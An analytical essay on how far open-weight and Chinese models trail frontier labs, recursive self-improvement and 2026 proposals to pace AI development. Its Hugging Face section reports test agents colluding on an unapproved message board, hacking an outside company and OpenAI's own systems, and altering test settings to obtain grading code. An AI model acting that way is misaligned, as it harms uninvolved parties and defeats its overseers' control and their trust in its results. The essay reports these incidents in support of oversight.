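In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model and looked for the first day a public closed model had scored as well. The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index, which combines many tests into one score. The table gives Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's figures, and an estimate for Chinese open-weight models by the UK's AI Security Institute, which NDTV reported.

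| Models compared with the best public closed models | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
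| All Chinese models compared with American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, because nobody had released a better open model in the meantime.

How long a lead lasts also depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity than most general estimates. Labs restrict the use of their models for cybersecurity more than most other uses, which might be slowing the copying. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are also about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture, which no lab restricts.

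The lag in months can shrink when the best models improve faster, even if followers are no closer in ability. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Before reasoning models, the best scores rose by about 6 points a year, so an 8-point gain would have taken 16 months. With reasoning models they rose by 14 points a year, so the same gain would take about seven months. Faster progress at the frontier could therefore explain much of the fall in the UK institute's estimate of the lag, from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

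All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. A lab that keeps its best model private for three months is three months further ahead than the table shows.

Even a leader that nobody copies has only a short time to make money from what its model can do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today will cost 43 cents in four months and 8 cents in a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 750 times less. The leader's own costs fall too, but the leader can't charge a high price for long unless it keeps improving its model.

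### China's shortage of chips

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce enough chips of its own. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

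The lag is surprisingly short compared with a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a follower that knew all the leader's methods but had a tenth of its computing power, and used all of it for training, would need about 15 months to reach the leader's present level. The actual lag is less than half that.

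Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave part of the explanation in December 2026, when he wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation it used. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's total budget may therefore be able to do a training run of similar size, though it would have much less left for experiments and for serving customers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

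American work probably explains some of the rest. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. Nobody has published a good estimate of the size of each part, so the current lag is a poor guide to how fast Chinese companies could advance without American work to draw on.

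### How a lead could grow by itself

Copying might matter less if AI took over the research through recursive self-improvement. Whether the leader would then pull further ahead depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, whose findings double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, they finish it in two months, and progress is speeding up. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress is slowing down. The pace stays constant if it takes six, meaning that each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before.

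Suppose that two companies follow this path, with the follower starting three months after the leader and copying nothing. If the work keeps growing at the same rate, the result is:

| | Each doubling takes a third more work | Each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work |
|---|---|---|
| Months needed for the first four doublings | 3, 2, 1.3, 0.9 | 3, 4, 5.3, 7.1 |
| Doublings completed after 3 months | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 1, follower 0 |
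| Doublings completed after 8 months | Leader 5, follower 2 | Leader 2, follower 1 |
| Leader's advantage in efficiency after 8 months | 8 times | 2 times |

The follower is always three months behind. If progress speeds up, the same three months put the leader further and further ahead. If progress slows down, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead. The follower finishes its second doubling at month 10 and the leader doesn't finish its third until month 12, so the companies are level between those months.

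The accelerating path can't continue forever, since it would fit an unlimited number of doublings into nine months. Davidson thought the most serious obstacle was that researchers must test their ideas in experiments that can take weeks on large numbers of chips. AI researchers might avoid some of this delay by planning experiments better and stopping them as soon as the answer is clear. If the leader reaches a limit, the follower reaches it three months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop the follower.

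### Has the acceleration begun?

The best public evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. That finding rests partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

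Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress well. The acceleration is clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

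METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause, but labs also use computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and that counting this increase brings AI's share below half. In the model he uses, making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress 2.1 times. If computing power for experiments also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold.

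In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more work researchers must be doing to double progress. Computing power for training hasn't grown faster, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done, and perhaps ten times now that they have made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

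In July, METR (2026) calculated a much lower figure that counts only help with coding. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. All these figures depend on simple formulas, but if Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold gain in researchers' output has only doubled the pace of progress. The shortage of experiments and the growing difficulty of the work are evidently limiting the pace a good deal.

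*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

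By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

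A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The lab might have changed quickly, or he might have been using the term for any help from AI. He gave no measurements, so the October report is better evidence about Google. The two labs may also really differ, in which case having a good coding model doesn't guarantee a doubling like Anthropic's.

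### Could a lead become decisive?

Arbel and Tokson don't think a country can win the AI race in any lasting sense, because the race has no endpoint. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but a country that falls behind in AI can keep working. A rival could stop it only by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Customers also switch easily between models, and a leader that hurries mostly shows its competitors what to build.

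They doubt that recursive self-improvement would change this, because returns to research usually diminish, and chips, factories and electricity would limit growth even if good ideas didn't run out. Once a rival's AI began improving itself too, the rival would soon catch up. They wrote this in May 2026, before METR's assessment, which weakens the case that returns are already diminishing quickly but doesn't show that growth could continue for long without more hardware.

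The opposing case is that even a short lead might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues against racing but acknowledges that a sudden jump to superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that such a state could locate and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense, leaving the rival unable to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence.

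The leader might also have less time than it hopes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a lab's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down. They think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

A country that stole the leader's model would still be at a disadvantage if it had fewer chips. A lab's researchers today are mostly people, and a company short of chips can still hire good ones. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, with a tenth as much computing power for their experiments. China's chip shortage may matter much more once research is automated than it has so far. Differences in chip supply would matter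 much less between American labs, some of which have as many chips as Anthropic or more.

Davidson thought that fully automated research might make software progress ten times as fast. Four months at that pace would produce as much progress as 40 months do now. That is somewhat less than the four years the Soviet Union took to copy the American atomic bomb, a lead the United States did not turn into lasting control. The comparison is imperfect, because the bomb didn't help anyone design countermeasures, plan an attack or build a better bomb. But it suggests that a lead of a few months could become decisive only if progress were extremely fast or rivals were unable to copy the leader.

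### What to measure

A better measure for settling the dispute would be the gap in capability, counting unreleased models on both sides. The lag in months can't settle it, because in the example above the lag stays the same whether or not the leader is pulling away. As the leader speeds up, the capability gap should widen if compounding is the stronger force, and stay about the same or shrink if copying is.

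The lag can still show whether followers are speeding up too. If the leader doubled its pace and a follower did not, the follower would fall about six months further behind each year. Nothing like that has happened among public models. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. So far, the public evidence favors the view that knowledge leaks, but it would not show a lead that labs are building in private.

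Labs could also report how much work each doubling of efficiency takes, since that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and of possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed them from the published assessment. Outsiders without such access could still learn something about copying by comparing how long rivals take to match models that anyone can use with how long they take to match restricted ones. If restricted models keep their lead much longer, followers are relying heavily on the leader's outputs. If not, rivals are finding the same methods themselves or learning them in other ways, and keeping a model private will do little to protect its maker's lead.

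## The slowdown of 2026: incidents, pauses and the pacing proposals

Until 2026, a lab that slowed down usually did so alone, and sometimes in secret, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. In September 2026, the heads of several competing labs publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. By early December, OpenAI had twice stopped some of its training and Anthropic had postponed some of its own, but the companies had not agreed on any limit to their speed.

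### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, although he had just set up his own AI company. No major lab paused. OpenAI might not have had much to stop, since Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

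Amodei still thinks labs could have done little with a pause then. He compares studying the dangers of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are a gold mine for safety research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the pause for research on dangerous behavior. But the signers also wanted labs and outside experts to write shared safety rules during those six months, and governments to set up regulators and audits. That work doesn't require a powerful model. In 2026, after their models had begun breaking into other people's systems, the companies were still discussing who should audit them.

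### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents also got into its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

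The damage was small, but Amodei cites the break-in as one of two reasons he came to favor a slowdown, the other being that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. A lab that tests its models one at a time could easily miss behavior that appears only when hundreds of copies work together.

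Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. Amodei wants every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

A supporter of rapid iteration could see the incident as a success, because a minor failure exposed a serious fault before the models were strong enough to do much harm. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the company may not have needed an accident to learn about the danger. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside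 systems. Uber's operators could have given their company similar warnings.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following weeks. Axios reported the first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), and OpenAI described the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 |
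| What came before it | The Hugging Face break-in | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| What OpenAI stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

A model reached the internet about a month after OpenAI announced the first pause, so the pause evidently hadn't solved the containment problem. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models with no live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release.

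Most of these changes make it harder for a model to escape without making it less likely to try, which may be one reason the pauses could be so short. Engineers can close off a network and check the result within days, but they have no comparable test of whether a thousand cooperating agents will stay within the limits of a task.

The pauses had little visible commercial cost. On September 29, during the second pause, OpenAI announced many products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant. Basu notes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Its revenue then stayed flat for two months, but rivals' products and the poor reception of GPT-6.2 are more likely causes than 11 days without training.

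The safety problems behind the pauses have probably been more damaging than the pauses themselves. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### From an option to a plan

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They included Amodei, Kaplan and Clark from Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. By mid-August it had 1,376 signers, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter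 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

The letter's signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes these as tools for slowing AI if it ever becomes necessary. Deseret News describes the letter as a request to slow down until people can be sure of controlling the models, which is more than the signers asked for. It makes sense to build the tools early, because nobody can verify a slowdown with equipment and agreements that don't exist yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation collapses if a firm can speed up unseen for long enough.

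On September 12, Amodei proposed using the option. An Anthropic researcher had resigned a few days before with a dire warning about AI, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
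2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei notes that bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. The arrangement would let rivals trust a promise to slow down without seeing each other's secrets.

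He acknowledges that the second step is legally difficult. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel, so the companies would need the government's help. They would also have to decide what counts as progress, a problem that became much more concrete in November.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly supported a slowdown. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body in July, modeled on the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that, before the events of September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before deployment.

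This agreement was unusual, but it committed the executives to very little. Huamani and Chan point out that any of their companies could have slowed its own models at any time. The proposals instead depended on everyone slowing together, and partly on regulation by a government that did not want to lose its advantage over China. An executive can sincerely support a collective slowdown, expect it never to happen, and keep racing.

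Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the industry could measure success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash. Airlines learned to do this under binding safety rules and after accidents such as the Comet crashes. AI companies had no such rules, and the White House preferred that they regulate themselves.

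### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

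| Layer | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External checks | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work |
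| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed |

The first layer covers training, which improves on rules that apply only at release. It also addresses the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train a more capable model, or requires it to stop, however great the danger.

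The auditors' task is also narrow. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If it chooses to check its models for dangerous behavior once a month, an auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether once a month is enough. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

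The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The signers said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. They agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and those meetings could become a place to discuss pacing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

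Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". In November, he wrote that it advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because the Accord does not require outside auditors to have an employee's access or to stay inside the company between audits. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the Accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

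### The limits proposed in November

Amodei's second essay outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He again rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

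Anthropic also adopted two limits of its own. It postponed pretraining new models until at least January 2027, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the first limit delays Anthropic, because that depends on when it would otherwise have begun. Measured from the start of November, the delay is at least two months. That is a real sacrifice for a company whose sales seem to follow the quality of its models. But Anthropic can use its chips for other work in the meantime, including reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, so its models may keep improving.

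The second limit is much smaller. If a lab builds a new frontier model every four months, even stopping all work on the next one for 14 days would slow progress by only about a tenth, and the lab could keep using its older models during the wait. By comparison, Patel proposed 90 days, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find its worrying capabilities.

Still, the 14-day rule applies at the right moment, because a hidden fault becomes harder to remove once a model has helped to write the code and training data for its successor. If the first two weeks of testing reveal a serious fault, Anthropic can extend the wait, before the fault has spread to the successor.

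On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This limit resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that it rises when labs produce evidence instead of at a fixed rate.

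Such a limit needs a measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, while a fixed set of test questions stops being useful once models can answer nearly all of them.

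Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable. A lab could also game the limit, for example by stopping pretraining just short of it and using the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, whose gains would not show up in perplexity.

His objection is persuasive, and the Hugging Face case strengthens it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and the agents broke into other systems apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. A limit on perplexity alone could push labs toward reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to produce that behavior. Perplexity might still be useful alongside tests of how long an agent can work by itself and how much it contributes to AI research.

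### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes new limits mainly because of the race with China. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that he has vowed not to "stifle" AI, and that his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, a government with fewer limits on how it uses AI may end up with the most powerful systems. Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and blamed Western cynicism and regulation. He sells the chips that all the racing labs need, so he benefits greatly when they go faster, but he could still be right about China.

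Another objection is that the leading labs want rules to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to do this. A month later, Yann LeCun accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would crush open models. Amodei's essay gives the objection some support, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

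Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. Embedded evaluators and risk assessments cost money, which a company earning $17 billion a quarter will hardly notice but a startup might. A limit on the most capable models would have the opposite effect, because it would hold back only the companies that had reached it while those behind them could continue at full speed. A company seeking to entrench itself would therefore want the evaluators and assessments without the limit, but Anthropic has asked for both.

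LeCun has also long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and that warnings about them are overblown. But the agents at Hugging Face didn't need human-level intelligence to do something that OpenAI had not asked for and could not immediately control.

A delay would also postpone whatever good AI can do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a six-month delay in reaching that point would mean about 300,000 more deaths. But by the same arithmetic, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about one in 27,000. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when the extra time would achieve little, which Amodei thinks was the case in 2023.

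Other critics think the companies are offering far too little. A campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In their view, two weeks of waiting and a voluntary accord let companies look responsible while they continue to race. This criticism fits the Accord well, because the Accord limits nobody's speed, but it is less fair to Anthropic's training delay, which its competitors have not matched.

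### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei answers the China objection by saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American labs are six months ahead, they can give up six months of progress before a Chinese lab catches up.

American labs gain the same total time for safety work however they spread the delay. Suppose they have a six-month lead and slow down while China keeps working at full speed. If they work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead each month, so China catches up after a year. If they work at three quarters of full speed, China catches up after two years. In both cases, the American labs gain six months in total for safety work.

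The estimates in the previous section put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. Taken literally, the rule therefore allows perhaps six months, which is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. A cautious government would use only part of that lead, because it can't see either side's unreleased models.

But the rule assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If part of it comes from copying, a slower leader also slows its followers. Let h be the share of Chinese progress that is homegrown, and assume that the rest moves at the American pace. The total delay available is then the lead divided by h:

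| Share of Chinese progress that is homegrown | Delay available with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| All | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months |
| Half | 12 months |
| A quarter | 24 months |

Half of China's progress would therefore have to come from American work for the gain to be even one year, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because Chinese labs have not yet copied everything in the models already on the market and could keep learning from them for a while after American progress slowed.

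A lab can delay for longer if it makes itself harder to copy. Better security would help, since a lab loses its lead when its latest model is stolen. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls on chips. If a shortage of chips held China to 80 percent of America's full speed, American labs could slow to 80 percent indefinitely without their lead shrinking. But so far the public lag has been shrinking, which suggests that China hasn't been much slower.

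The rule also barely covers what would happen after China caught up. If the United States still had far more chips, its labs might speed up again and regain their lead, in which case using up the lead would be less dangerous than Amodei implies. But if AI systems could by then improve themselves very quickly, even a few weeks of parity with China might matter a great deal. The rule therefore works best as a rough limit on how much the United States slows down on its own, and it would not apply if China slowed down too.

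Chinese officials are showing some signs of worry. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported.

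None of this is a promise to slow down. A country in second place has reason to welcome restraint by the leader, whatever it thinks of the risk. But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline is useful even if the two governments don't trust each other, because both want to know quickly whether a rival ordered a strange attack or a runaway model caused it.

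### Promises and actions

By early December 2026, most of the measures that would slow the whole field were still proposals:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pauses in training at OpenAI | Two completed, of two weeks and 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | In progress, until at least January 2027 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted by the company |
| Outside evaluators inside labs | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on what they can see or publish |
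| The Accord's four layers | Promised by six companies |
| Shared limits on speed or capability | Proposed, with no agreed measure |
| A US law on pacing | Proposed |
| A slowdown coordinated with China | Proposed, with early steps toward an incident hotline |

A single company could carry out each of the completed and current measures without asking anyone, and all of them are short or easy to reverse. The embedded evaluators may turn out to matter most, since every later agreement depends on somebody being able to check it. METR has already used its access to estimate how fast Anthropic is moving.

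The pace of releases has not visibly fallen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in November, two months after their leaders called for a slowdown. The companies had begun work on those models well before September, so the releases don't prove the calls were insincere. If Anthropic's delay has an effect, it will appear in 2027's models, and by then outsiders will also know whether any rival also delayed.
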